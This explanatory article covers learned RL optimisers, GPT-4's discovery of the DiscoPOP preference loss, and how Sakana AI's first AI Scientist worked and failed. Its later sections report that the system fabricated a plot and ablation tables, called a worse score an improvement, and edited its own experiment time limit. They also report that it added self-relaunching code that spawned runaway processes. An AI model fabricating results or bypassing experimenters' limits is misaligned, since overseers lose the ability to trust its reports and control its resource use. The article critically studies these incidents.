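OPEN is a small recurrent network, which means it carries a memory from one step to the next. It runs separately for every weight in the agent, with 19 inputs:

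- the weight's current value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients, with each gradient or average split into a sign and a logarithm of its size;
- how far the whole training run has progressed, and how far the agent has got with the current batch of data;
- how deep in the network the weight lies;
- the dormancy of the neuron the weight feeds into, which is that neuron's average activity divided by the average for its layer.

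The network outputs three numbers, m, e and δ. The change to the weight is 0.001·m·exp(0.001·e). For weights in the policy network, OPEN adds 0.001·δ times a random number, so it can learn when to make the agent explore. OPEN then subtracts the average change across all weights, which prevents numerical failures.

OPEN uses evolution strategies to train its optimisers on only the agents' final scores. Training an optimiser for one environment took about 16 to 32 days on a single graphics card, and training one for four games together took about 60. VeLO, a general-purpose learned optimiser from Google, took the equivalent of 4,000 months on one specialised chip, yet it does poorly in reinforcement learning.

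When the researchers trained and tested OPEN on the same environment, it beat every other optimiser in three of four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games. It was about level with an existing optimiser in the fourth and with the hand-designed optimisers in Ant. A single OPEN optimiser trained on all four games had a higher average score than Adam, which no other learned optimiser managed. It roughly doubled Adam's score in Asterix but fell slightly behind in Freeway and Space Invaders. The training objective divided each score by Adam's, so a large gain in one game could outweigh small losses in others.

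When Goldie and colleagues removed the dormancy input, inactive neurons increased and scores fell sharply. The learned noise helped in Deep Sea, a test where the agent must choose "right" many times in a row to earn a large reward, but only once OPEN had separate update rules for the policy and the value network. OPEN added more noise in larger versions of the task, even though the task's size was not an input.

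### How OPEN transferred

To test transfer, the researchers trained OPEN on randomly generated gridworlds, small grids with walls and objects that give reward. They then tested it on three other families of gridworld and three mazes, using agents with networks both smaller and larger than in training. OPEN beat Adam in every case. It also did better at most other training lengths, and the only exceptions were among the shortest runs.

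Craftax-Classic, FLAIR's fast version of the survival game Crafter, was a harder test because it works quite differently from a gridworld. Without tuning, OPEN did much better there than Adam with settings tuned on gridworlds, but slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself. OPEN was also slower, taking 87 seconds for a set of Breakout runs that took 53 with Adam.

Lu and colleagues could plot the drift network and infer a rule from it because it depended on only two quantities, r and A. This isn't possible with OPEN, which has 19 inputs and a memory. Goldie and colleagues say that this makes it difficult to make strong claims about its behaviour.

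### Evolved networks, formulas and language models

By 2025 researchers could also ask a language model to write the algorithm. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with the older methods. Four of the five authors were at Oxford, including Foerster and Whiteson, who jointly supervised the work. The team tested the methods on LPO's drift function, on LPG (an older learned update rule), on OPEN with and without memory, and on a simpler optimiser whose only inputs are the weight, its gradient and past gradients.

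The baseline method trained a network directly, usually with evolution strategies. Distillation then trained a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first. Symbolic distillation instead searched for a formula that gave nearly the same outputs. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, started from a hand-designed algorithm, proposed a new one in code, received its score and then proposed another. This set-up builds on DiscoPOP, a 2024 system for finding loss functions to train language models on preferences.

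Goldie and colleagues left out evolving formulas directly, because it needs too many training runs. The search for Lion, an earlier optimiser, evaluated 30,000 candidate formulas, while a language model typically needs only tens of attempts.

Their overall ratings were as follows:

| Method | Extra environment data | Search time | Speed in use | Readability | Scaling to complex algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
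| Network trained directly | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distilled, same size | None | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distilled, smaller | None | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distilled into a formula | None | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

Distillation needs no extra data only because the first network already exists, so its full cost includes training that network.

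For the drift function, the language model's proposals did worst on the environments used in the search and best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the proposals' similarity to PPO. In one published conversation, PPO scores 0.970. The model's first proposal crashes, the corrected version scores 0.975, and the next two score 0.941 and 0.630. The corrected version, which was the best the model found for Ant, penalizes a good action by |A|·(log(r) − ε)² when log(r) exceeds ε, and has a matching penalty for bad actions. At r = 0.5 and A = −1, it makes the action more likely again, the same rollback that Lu and colleagues had found in their evolved network.

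Readable code also makes oddities easier to find. The best drift function from the search on MinAtar multiplies a non-negative quantity by the advantage and then replaces negative results with zero. The drift is therefore zero for bad actions, so it doesn't limit how far an update can reduce their probability.

The language model was clearly best for the simple optimiser, both in and out of the training environments. The comparison slightly favoured it, because its proposed algorithms used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments. The language model failed badly with memoryless OPEN, which has many inputs, and many of its proposals caused errors. Formulas also failed, and the one found for Ant does not use the current gradient but returns a constant plus a little noise. The researchers could not use the language model for LPG because they had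 no suitable hand-designed algorithm to start from.

Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model when the algorithm has few, easily understood inputs and a good starting point exists. For algorithms with many inputs, they recommend training a network. If the network has little or no memory, they suggest then distilling it into another of the same size, which sometimes improves generalisation with little extra computation. Formulas were readable but seldom generalised better, although the work on Lion had suggested they would. Because the searches required so much computation, the researchers ran each one only once, so some of the differences may be luck. Much stronger language models have appeared since o3-mini, so its failure with OPEN may no longer be typical.

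### Algorithms that fail in new environments

An algorithm found on a few environments can fail on others. The environments used in the search are called the meta-train set, and those used to evaluate the algorithm afterwards are the meta-test set. In the 2025 comparison, formulas distilled from the two memoryless optimisers trained on MinAtar produced invalid numbers on new environments, so training failed. The version of OPEN with memory did well on the MinAtar games it had trained on, but on new environments it did worse than a language model's proposal, which barely differed from Adam.

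LPG had shown the same problem on a larger scale. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind trained it on toy environments, mostly small grids, and tested it on Atari games. It beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on a few games but did worse overall. Its Atari scores improved quickly as the researchers added training environments, especially certain kinds, such as those with delayed rewards.

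The choice of environments matters as well as the number. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), Matthew Jackson, Foerster and six others applied the regret-based selection of levels to the outer loop. Their method, GROOVE, trains LPG on gridworlds where LPG falls far behind a reference algorithm. The resulting rule's average score was higher than ordinary LPG's on 39 of 57 Atari games, lower on 17 and the same on one. It was still worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

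Learned optimisation outside reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which learned methods failed on problems unlike those they were trained on, while classical algorithms continued to work.

LPO is the main exception, since it was trained on a single robot and still improved on PPO for others. But the search for it started from PPO and was limited to valid drift functions of two quantities that mean the same thing in every environment. These restrictions probably helped LPO transfer, but also kept it from becoming a very different algorithm. Since a search can overfit to whatever it is scored on, *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for language-model agents, keeps the meta-test tasks hidden.

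## 2024: A language model that proposes training objectives

FLAIR's evolved algorithms were neural networks, and people had to choose each network's inputs and outputs in advance. A language model can instead write an algorithm directly as code. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, for other language models.

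Chris Lu, then at both Sakana AI and FLAIR, shared first authorship of the paper with Samuel Holt and Claudio Fanconi of the University of Cambridge. Foerster, Robert Lange of Sakana AI and Mihaela van der Schaar of Cambridge supervised the project.

### Preference optimisation

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Each example has a prompt x, an answer y_w that a rater preferred, and an answer y_l that the rater rejected. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward of the language model's answers. A penalty of strength β keeps the model from drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this stage.

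Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that the best policy for a given reward r has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the difference in reward is βρ, where

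ρ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The log-ratio ρ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. It starts at 0. If the model now gives the preferred answer twice its original probability and the rejected answer half, ρ is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39.

DPO assumes that a rater chooses y_w with probability σ(βρ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Making the observed choices as probable as possible then means minimising the logistic loss

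−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

With β = 0.05, the loss in the example falls from 0.693 to 0.659. The loss always falls as ρ grows, so training pushes ρ up, but this doesn't necessarily make good answers more likely. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for a library that many researchers use for this kind of training, DPO typically works by making the rejected answers less likely.

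Replacing the logistic loss with another function of βρ gives a different algorithm. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − βρ) gives SLiC, and the squared loss (βρ − 1)² gives IPO. People had designed all of these by hand, often changing only a few lines of code.

### Propose, train and score

The search repeats five steps:

1. A program prompts GPT-4 with the code and scores of four existing losses, and asks for a new one that will score higher.
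2. GPT-4 returns its reasoning, a name for the loss and a Python function. The function receives the log-probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the two answers, and it must return one loss for each pair.
3. A short test checks that the code runs and that its output has the right shape. If not, the program sends back the error message and asks again.
4. The program fine-tunes a language model with the new loss and leaves every other setting as it was for DPO.
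5. It scores the resulting model on a benchmark, adds the score to the conversation and asks for the next proposal.

The model being trained was a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that other developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Its preference data came from Argilla DPO Mix 7K, a public collection of about 7,000 pairs. The benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4, which also proposed the losses, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10.

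Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses. Each training run took about half an hour on eight Nvidia A100 graphics chips, so training took roughly 400 chip-hours in total, not counting the evaluations. They give no price but say GPT-4 is expensive to use. The evolutionary search for Learnt Policy Optimisation had needed about 200 times as many runs, though each trained only a simulated robot.

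The researchers had first tried the loop on a problem that took less compute, classifying the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. GPT-4 began with a variant of the standard loss, adjusted it, tried a squared error and then combined the two, which raised accuracy again. The best losses also worked in other networks and in longer training runs. When the researchers withheld the scores, GPT-4's proposals improved less over successive attempts, so it was using the scores.

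### Eighteen proposals

The published log of one search for preference losses contains 18 proposals. Four failed the code test, three of them because the function averaged the losses into a single number. Of the 14 that ran, only one beat DPO's score of 7.888.

Some of GPT-4's reasoning was wrong. After its first proposal scored 7.709, it wrote that this loss had outperformed the hinge and squared losses, which had scored higher, at 7.881 and 7.840. It later claimed that a loss scoring 7.738 had slightly beaten DPO, although DPO had scored higher. Another proposal was meant to give "more recent decisions" more weight, but its code weighted examples by their position in the batch, which is unrelated to their age when the dataset is fixed.

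That proposal scored 7.872, close to DPO, and GPT-4 used the result as a reason to try other weightings. Its next proposal beat DPO, scoring 7.941. It multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9 and also halves it for any pair where ρ is below zero, on the theory that such pairs may be labelling errors. GPT-4 called it Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss, or PADLL. A search like this can find a useful loss even when the argument for it is bad, because losses are selected by their benchmark scores.

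### The DiscoPOP formula

The loss that the researchers singled out came from elsewhere in the search. GPT-4 called it the Log Ratio Modulated Loss, and they renamed it Discovered Preference Optimisation, or DiscoPOP. It blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one:

f(βρ) = (1 − σ(βρ/τ))·log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ)·e^(−βρ), with τ = 0.05.

The weight σ(βρ/τ) is close to 0 when the model leans towards the rejected answer, so DiscoPOP then behaves like DPO. As the model leans more strongly towards the preferred answer, the weight approaches 1 and the exponential loss dominates. In the search, β and τ were both 0.05, so the weight was σ(ρ).

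The table gives values for β = 0.05. The slope is the change in the loss for a small increase in ρ, and training moves ρ in the opposite direction to the slope.

| ρ | Weight on exponential loss | DPO loss | DPO slope | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.00 | 1.313 | −0.037 | 1.313 | −0.037 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.754 | −0.026 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.025 | 0.847 | +0.039 |
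| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.658 | −0.024 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.313 | −0.013 | 0.368 | −0.018 |

At ρ = 20, the exponential loss still has a steeper slope than DPO's loss, so DiscoPOP updates the model more strongly than DPO does on pairs the model already gets right.

### The dip and the hump

DPO's loss is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as ρ grows, so it has no separate dips where optimization could get stuck. DiscoPOP's loss falls to a dip at ρ = −2.37, rises to a hump at 1.44 and then falls again. It rises between those points because the weight shifts quickly from the logistic loss to the larger exponential loss.

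Every pair starts at ρ = 0, between the dip and the hump. Lu and colleagues describe the gradient there as negative, but their formula gives a positive slope. The first training steps therefore push the model towards the rejected answers, and more strongly than DPO would push it towards the preferred ones. Most pairs must still get over the hump for the method to work, perhaps through the randomness of training on small batches. In the published training curves for four losses, DiscoPOP favoured the preferred answers in test pairs least often, but its MT-Bench score was slightly higher than DPO's.

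The researchers call the shape surprising and suggest that it might help by adding randomness or acting as a curriculum. They also suggest that the dip could catch badly labelled pairs. To check this, they looked at an experiment in which a model learned to write positive film reviews, and found that 1.35% of the training pairs fell between the dip and the hump. A sentiment classifier's scores for the two reviews in these pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs, so a rater could more easily have mixed them up.

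This is weak support because pairs of nearly equal answers would probably stay near ρ = 0 under DPO too, and the researchers didn't make that comparison. The averages in their table are also consistent only if another 6% of pairs, outside this region, were almost as close, at 1.14.

### Results on other tasks

Seven discovered losses beat DPO on MT-Bench. DiscoPOP ranked sixth among them, 0.028 points above DPO. The published version of the same Gemma model, which its developers had also trained with DPO, scored 0.078 points lower than the researchers' own DPO run, so two models trained with the same loss differed by more than DiscoPOP's lead. With about 100 losses tried, a few would have beaten DPO by luck.

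The researchers therefore tested the best losses on other tasks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 841 instructions. The model trained with DiscoPOP had a win rate of 13.21% against GPT-4, compared with 11.23% for DPO, with standard errors of about one point. For the second task, the researchers used about 8,000 preference pairs to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives percentage win rates, corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. The starting model is the model before preference training.

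| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, against starting model | Summaries, against human-preferred ones | Summaries, against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.81 | 63.34 | 82.82 | 54.64 |
| DPO, published model | 7.810 | 14.73 | 59.88 | not tested | not tested |
| DBAQL, best in the search | 7.978 | 11.41 | 54.40 | 78.68 | 55.14 |
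| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.89 | 64.14 | 76.13 | 55.64 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.55 | 64.41 | 76.23 | 50.38 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.78 | 65.18 | 81.88 | 55.10 |

DBAQL, the loss with the highest score in the search, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP did best on that benchmark when compared against the starting model, but it was level with the published DPO model when compared against GPT-4. In summarisation, DPO was ahead of DiscoPOP on three of the four measures, if win rates without the length correction are included, but two of those three gaps were within the standard error.

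In the film-review task, a small model, GPT-2, was trained to write positive reviews at several values of β, though the search that found DiscoPOP had used only β = 0.05. DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO while staying closer to the reference model at β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. It failed at β = 0.01, where the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. This may be because the formula then puts the dip at about ρ = −12 and the hump at about 7, so a pair has to move five times as far to get from one to the other as it does at β = 0.05. At β = 2.5 and above, training produced invalid numbers.

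On this evidence, DiscoPOP is a competitive loss function, but the paper's description of it as state of the art is too strong. The standard errors don't cover the variation between training runs, and the gap between the two DPO models suggests this variation is large. The researchers also picked DiscoPOP from the seven losses partly for its results on these other tasks, so the tasks weren't a fully independent test of it.

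### What people still did

The paper's abstract describes discovery "without (expert) human intervention", which is true only inside the loop. People chose the problem, the model, the data and the benchmark. They also wrote the prompt and the program that trained and scored each model, and reduced the task to filling in one function with four inputs.

In five of the seven best losses, including DiscoPOP, GPT-4's code used ρ without first multiplying it by β, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss. The researchers fixed this by adding the constant τ. They then ran further tests, worked out what the formula did and wrote the paper.

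GPT-4 had done several parts of a researcher's job: it proposed an idea, implemented it and revised it after seeing the result. In its announcement, Sakana AI called the approach LLM², or "LLM-squared", because one language model was improving the training of others. The company suggested using the same loop to design network components and optimisers, and looked forward to a fully automated AI researcher that improves itself in an open-ended way. Two months later it released The AI Scientist, which also automated the choice of idea and the writing of the paper.

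### An alignment method, and its later use

DiscoPOP is a method for aligning models with human preferences. Developers use such methods to make models more useful and less likely to give harmful answers. The tests covered only usefulness, since they measured the quality of conversation and summaries and the cheerfulness of film reviews. Whether discoveries of this kind make up for faster progress in AI capabilities is a separate question. Lu and colleagues call the work a small step towards "code-level self-improvement" that could lead to unintended behaviour. In the checklist for the NeurIPS conference, where they published the work, they stated that the paper posed no risk requiring safeguards for released models and data.

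Hugging Face's public training library now offers the loss as one of more than a dozen options, though this is little evidence of how many people use it. The library's manual repeats the claim that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three further tasks, but on one of them, summarisation, DPO did slightly better on most measures. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compared a new loss with methods including DPO and the more recent SimPO and AlphaDPO, but not with DiscoPOP.

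Later work gives some support to the idea of a non-convex loss. *DPO Unchained* (2025) compared a different family of non-convex losses with the exponential loss on a small Gemma model and found that non-convexity could help, though the experiment averaged only two runs. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) learns part of the objective on simulated robot tasks, transfers it to language models, and suggests combining that part with DiscoPOP. Goldie and colleagues reused the loop itself in their 2025 comparison.

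## August 2024: How the first AI Scientist worked

The first version of The AI Scientist starts from a small template of experiment code written by people. A language model then proposes ideas that it can test by changing this code, runs the experiments and writes a paper about each idea. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the system and includes ten of its papers in full.

### Who built it

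Chris Lu, who belonged to both Sakana AI and FLAIR, shared first authorship with Cong Lu of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute in Canada, and with Robert Lange of Sakana AI. Foerster, Jeff Clune of UBC and David Ha of Sakana AI supervised the project together.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the later article in *Nature*, lists the authors' contributions. Chris Lu conceived the original idea and structure, built the first working system and led the development of the template-based version. Cong Lu shares credit for the original ideas, including using a coding assistant to run the experiments, and wrote core parts of the code. Lange conceived the Automated Reviewer and wrote core parts of it. Foerster contributed "advice, feedback and writing".

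One of the project's leaders was therefore a member of FLAIR, but he was also affiliated with Sakana AI, so it is impossible to say how much of his work belonged to each. In its announcement, Sakana AI presents the system as its own and names FLAIR, Clune and Cong Lu as collaborators.

### The template

The researchers prepared three templates. The first trains diffusion models on points in two dimensions. The second trains a small language model on Shakespeare and two other collections of text. The third is for studying grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples.

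Each template has a script that trains a small model and records the results, a script that plots them, and an empty paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use. The researchers also supplied one or two simple ideas as examples, such as changing the batch size.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a data point, and a network predicts that noise from the noisy point and the step number t. To generate a new point, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

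The preprint of the *Nature* article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), prints the diffusion template in full. The template trains a network for 10,000 steps on each of four shapes (a circle, a dinosaur, a line and a pair of crescents called "moons"). It then generates 10,000 points and estimates their KL divergence from the real ones. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so lower is better. People had therefore chosen the subject, data, baseline and measure of success before the language model did anything.

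### Ideas and the novelty check

The program sends the language model the template's code and all earlier ideas, and tells it to act as "an ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish. The model must propose something it can test with that code and no other data. It returns a title, a plan for the experiments, and ratings from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The model can revise the idea in up to three rounds, and the program then adds it to the archive it sends next time. This imitates evolutionary search, with the language model producing the variations.

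The ratings provide little information about an idea. In a published run on grokking, the example idea that people supplied has ratings of 6, 4 and 4, while each of the last ten ideas has an 8 or 9 on every scale.

The model next searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, and sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. The program discards the idea if the model finds a paper that overlaps significantly with it. Otherwise the idea counts as novel, so a badly worded search can let an old idea through. Of the last ten grokking ideas, the check rejected two, which the model had rated 9 and 8 for novelty.

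Lu and colleagues analysed one diffusion paper in detail. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came up with the paper's idea in the sixth round of a run. A diffusion model has to reproduce both the overall shape of the data and its fine detail, so Claude proposed splitting the network into a "global" branch and a "local" branch and changing the balance between them over the denoising steps. Claude rated the idea 9 for interest and 8 for both novelty and feasibility. The idea passed the novelty check.

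### Running the experiments

Aider, an open-source coding assistant that lets a language model edit existing code, carries out the experiments:

1. Aider receives the idea and the baseline results, and plans up to five experiments.
2. It edits the training script for the first experiment, and the program runs the script with a fixed command.
3. If the script crashes or takes longer than 7,200 seconds, the program sends back the error. Aider has up to four attempts to fix it. In some runs it tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster.
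4. Aider records the results in a notes file, revises the plan and goes on to the next experiment.
5. When the experiments are over, Aider edits the plotting script and describes every figure in the notes. The system cannot see images, so it depends on these descriptions when it writes the paper.

For the diffusion idea, Claude replaced the template's network with two, whose outputs it combined as

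w₁(t)·global(x, t) + w₂(t)·local(Ux, t),

where x is the noisy point and U is a layer meant to turn its two coordinates into four. A third network calculates the weights w₁ and w₂ from the step number, and they always add up to 1. Claude first tried fixed, equal weights, then learned ones. It then recorded how the learned weights changed over the steps, and finally made the weight network larger.

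### Writing the paper

Aider fills in the empty paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, and is instructed to use only results from the notes and figures. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds to find papers to cite, and copies their bibliographic entries from the database so that the references are real. After one more pass to remove repetition, it compiles the paper, with up to five rounds to correct LaTeX errors.

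The Automated Reviewer, which in 2024 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the finished text and scores it by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### One paper and its errors

The result for the diffusion idea was an 11-page paper called "DualScale Diffusion". Its abstract reports that the method reduced KL divergence by up to 12.8%. These are the KL divergences from its table of results:

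| Shape | Baseline | Fixed equal weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, recorded | Larger weight network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.345 |
| Dinosaur | 0.989 | 0.820 | 0.871 | 1.034 | 0.862 |
| Line | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Moons | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.093 |

The researchers confirmed that the main numbers matched the experiment logs. They praised the experimental plan, the mathematical description and the new plots, but found these faults:

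- The local branch used only the first two of the four numbers from U. The "upscaling" was therefore just an extra linear layer, although the paper's equations give the branch all four.
- The paper says the experiments ran on Nvidia V100 chips. They ran on H100s, and the system had no way of knowing which. It also guessed the version of its software.
- For the moons, the paper reports a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)", which is a deterioration.
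- Some results carry labels from the log, such as "Run 2", and the paper includes intermediate results that a researcher would normally leave out.
- The bibliography has only nine entries. One work appears in it twice.

They also doubted the paper's explanation, because nothing in the design makes one branch handle overall shape and the other detail. They thought the network worked more like a mixture of experts, an existing design in which a small network decides how much to rely on each of several others. They compared the AI Scientist to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

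The table raises a more basic doubt about whether the method works at all. On the dinosaur, where the paper claims its largest gain, fixed equal weights did better than the learned weights it presents as its main innovation. The run that recorded the weights seems to have used the same network as the run before it, yet the dinosaur score went from 0.871 to 1.034, a larger difference than the claimed gain of 0.127. With only one training run per setting, the 12.8% gain may be luck. The final version also took twice as long to train as the baseline, 75 seconds against 37, and Claude never compared it with a single network of the same total size.

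The Automated Reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. It objected to the simple datasets, which people had required the AI Scientist to use, and to the amount of computing needed. It missed the upscaling error and criticised an "autoencoder aggregator" that the paper does not contain.

### Failures in the other papers

Some language-modelling ideas appeared to work because the altered code leaked later characters to the model that was supposed to predict them. In a paper on writing styles, the style labels seem to have been random, and Lu and colleagues suspected that the method did well partly because it made the network larger. One grokking paper contained an invented plot. That paper and another had no related-work section.

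The system sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger. It also sometimes changed the metric and then compared its new score with the baseline's score on the old metric. An early version of the writing prompt required ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up a whole table of results. The researchers say they solved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

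The AI Scientist could also fix human mistakes. The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and the system fixed this in every run that produced a paper.

"The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints of ideas worth following up rather than take them at face value, and to check the code by hand before trusting any result.

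### Results by research area and language model

The researchers ran each template with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In each run, the model generated 50 ideas in addition to the one or two examples. The scores come from the Automated Reviewer.

| Area | Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments succeeded | Papers completed | Mean score | Highest score |
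|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | 5 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 | 5 |
| Diffusion | Llama | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 | 3 |
| Language | Claude | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Language | GPT-4o | 52 | 44 | 30 | 16 | 3.25 | 5 |
| Language | DeepSeek | 52 | 37 | 23 | 23 | 3.21 | 4 |
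| Language | Llama | 52 | 41 | 21 | 21 | 2.31 | 3 |
| Grokking | Claude | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek | 51 | 46 | 38 | 36 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Grokking | Llama | 51 | 36 | 30 | 30 | 2.00 | 3 |

In total, 616 ideas led to 290 papers. Claude had the highest mean score in every area. Many of GPT-4o's papers failed at the last stage because their LaTeX would not compile, and DeepSeek often failed to use Aider's commands correctly. Papers by DeepSeek and Llama often lacked sections or results.

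Each model judged the novelty of its own ideas, so the novelty column can't show which model was more original. GPT-4o rated all 51 of its grokking ideas as novel, which may only mean that it applied a lenient standard.

An accepted NeurIPS paper scores about 6 on average. The report's abstract says the system can produce papers that "exceed the acceptance threshold", but the highest score in any run was exactly 6, reached only in Claude's diffusion run. None of the ten papers the researchers chose to publish in the report scored above 5.

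These results date from 2024, and every language model in the table has since had much stronger successors. The report describes Aider's ability to solve 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, as a "remarkable success rate".

### What the $15 leaves out

The report puts the cost at less than $15 a paper. A run cost about $250 with Claude, $300 with GPT-4o, $120 with Llama and $10 with DeepSeek. That works out to between $7 and $13 per completed paper for Claude but between $19 and $23 for GPT-4o, so the $15 figure doesn't hold for every model. These per-paper costs include the money spent on ideas that failed.

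Most of the cost was language-model fees. The researchers call the cost of computing negligible, and their totals seem to leave it out. A run took about 12 hours on eight H100 chips, or 96 chip-hours, and renting those would have cost more than the $10 total for a DeepSeek run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, computing would add $192 to a run and raise the cost of Claude's language-modelling papers from $12.50 to about $22 each. The researchers note that cheaper chips would probably have been about as fast, because the experiments were so small. Most machine-learning research needs larger experiments, which would cost far more.

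The figure also excludes the cost of people's work. The researchers wrote the templates, prompts and example ideas, and somebody has to check each paper's code before using its results. An hour of a researcher's time can easily cost more than $15. The cost of each correct and interesting result would be more useful to a laboratory, but the report doesn't estimate it.

### How open-ended the system was

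The title of the 2024 report calls the system's work "open-ended", and parts of the design justify the term. The model chooses its own ideas, can rewrite any part of the experiment code, and adds each idea to an archive that influences later ones. In principle, reviews of finished papers also go into the archive, so the system can build on its own discoveries. Sakana AI described the system in its announcement as already doing this.

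In the reported experiments, the researchers had the system generate all its ideas without waiting for reviews of earlier papers, so that they could run more work in parallel. The system could respond to results within one project, over at most five experiments, but nothing it found in one paper affected the next. Leaving out feedback from earlier papers did not lower average review scores, so the researchers had no evidence that the system improved by building on its own work.

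Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires a system to keep producing artefacts that are harder to predict. A run of about 50 ideas is too short to show this, and the published grokking run suggests the opposite. Ideas 44, 45 and 46 were to track the rank of the network's weights, the entropy of its internal representations and the mutual information between its layers, respectively, before, during and after grokking. Someone who had read the first two could come close to guessing the third. Lu and colleagues also found that different runs, and even different language models, often produced very similar ideas.

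The template also prevented the system from downloading new data or moving to a different subject. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues call the template-based version a "focused mode" and use "open-ended" for the 2025 version, which has no template and writes its own starting code.

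## The edits to its own time limit, and what they show

The first AI Scientist could change any part of its experiment script, and some of its changes caused trouble on the computers it ran on. Lu and colleagues describe four kinds of incident in the 2024 report:

- In one run, the system added code that made the script start itself again. Python processes multiplied until somebody stepped in.
- In another run, it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network being trained, after every single update. The copies took up nearly a terabyte.
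- It occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries.
- In "some cases", when an experiment ran past the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiment.

They add that bypassing an experimenter's constraints may have implications for AI safety. They mostly leave out the details needed to judge how serious these incidents were, such as where the time limit was stored.

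### The two published changes

Sakana AI included screenshots of two of the changes in its announcement, under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Two of its six authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also worked on The AI Scientist, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

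The first screenshot shows the language model raising the time limit from two hours to four. It had received a message that its second run timed out after 7,200 seconds, and it replied that the script needed a longer limit or some other way to handle time-outs.

In the second, the model edited the experiment script to call os.system, which runs a command as if someone had typed it. The command started the same script again. The model explained that the next experiment would now begin automatically when the current one ended. But every new copy contained the same call, so it launched another. A Python program that calls os.system normally waits for the command to finish, which would explain why the old processes stayed open while new ones piled up.

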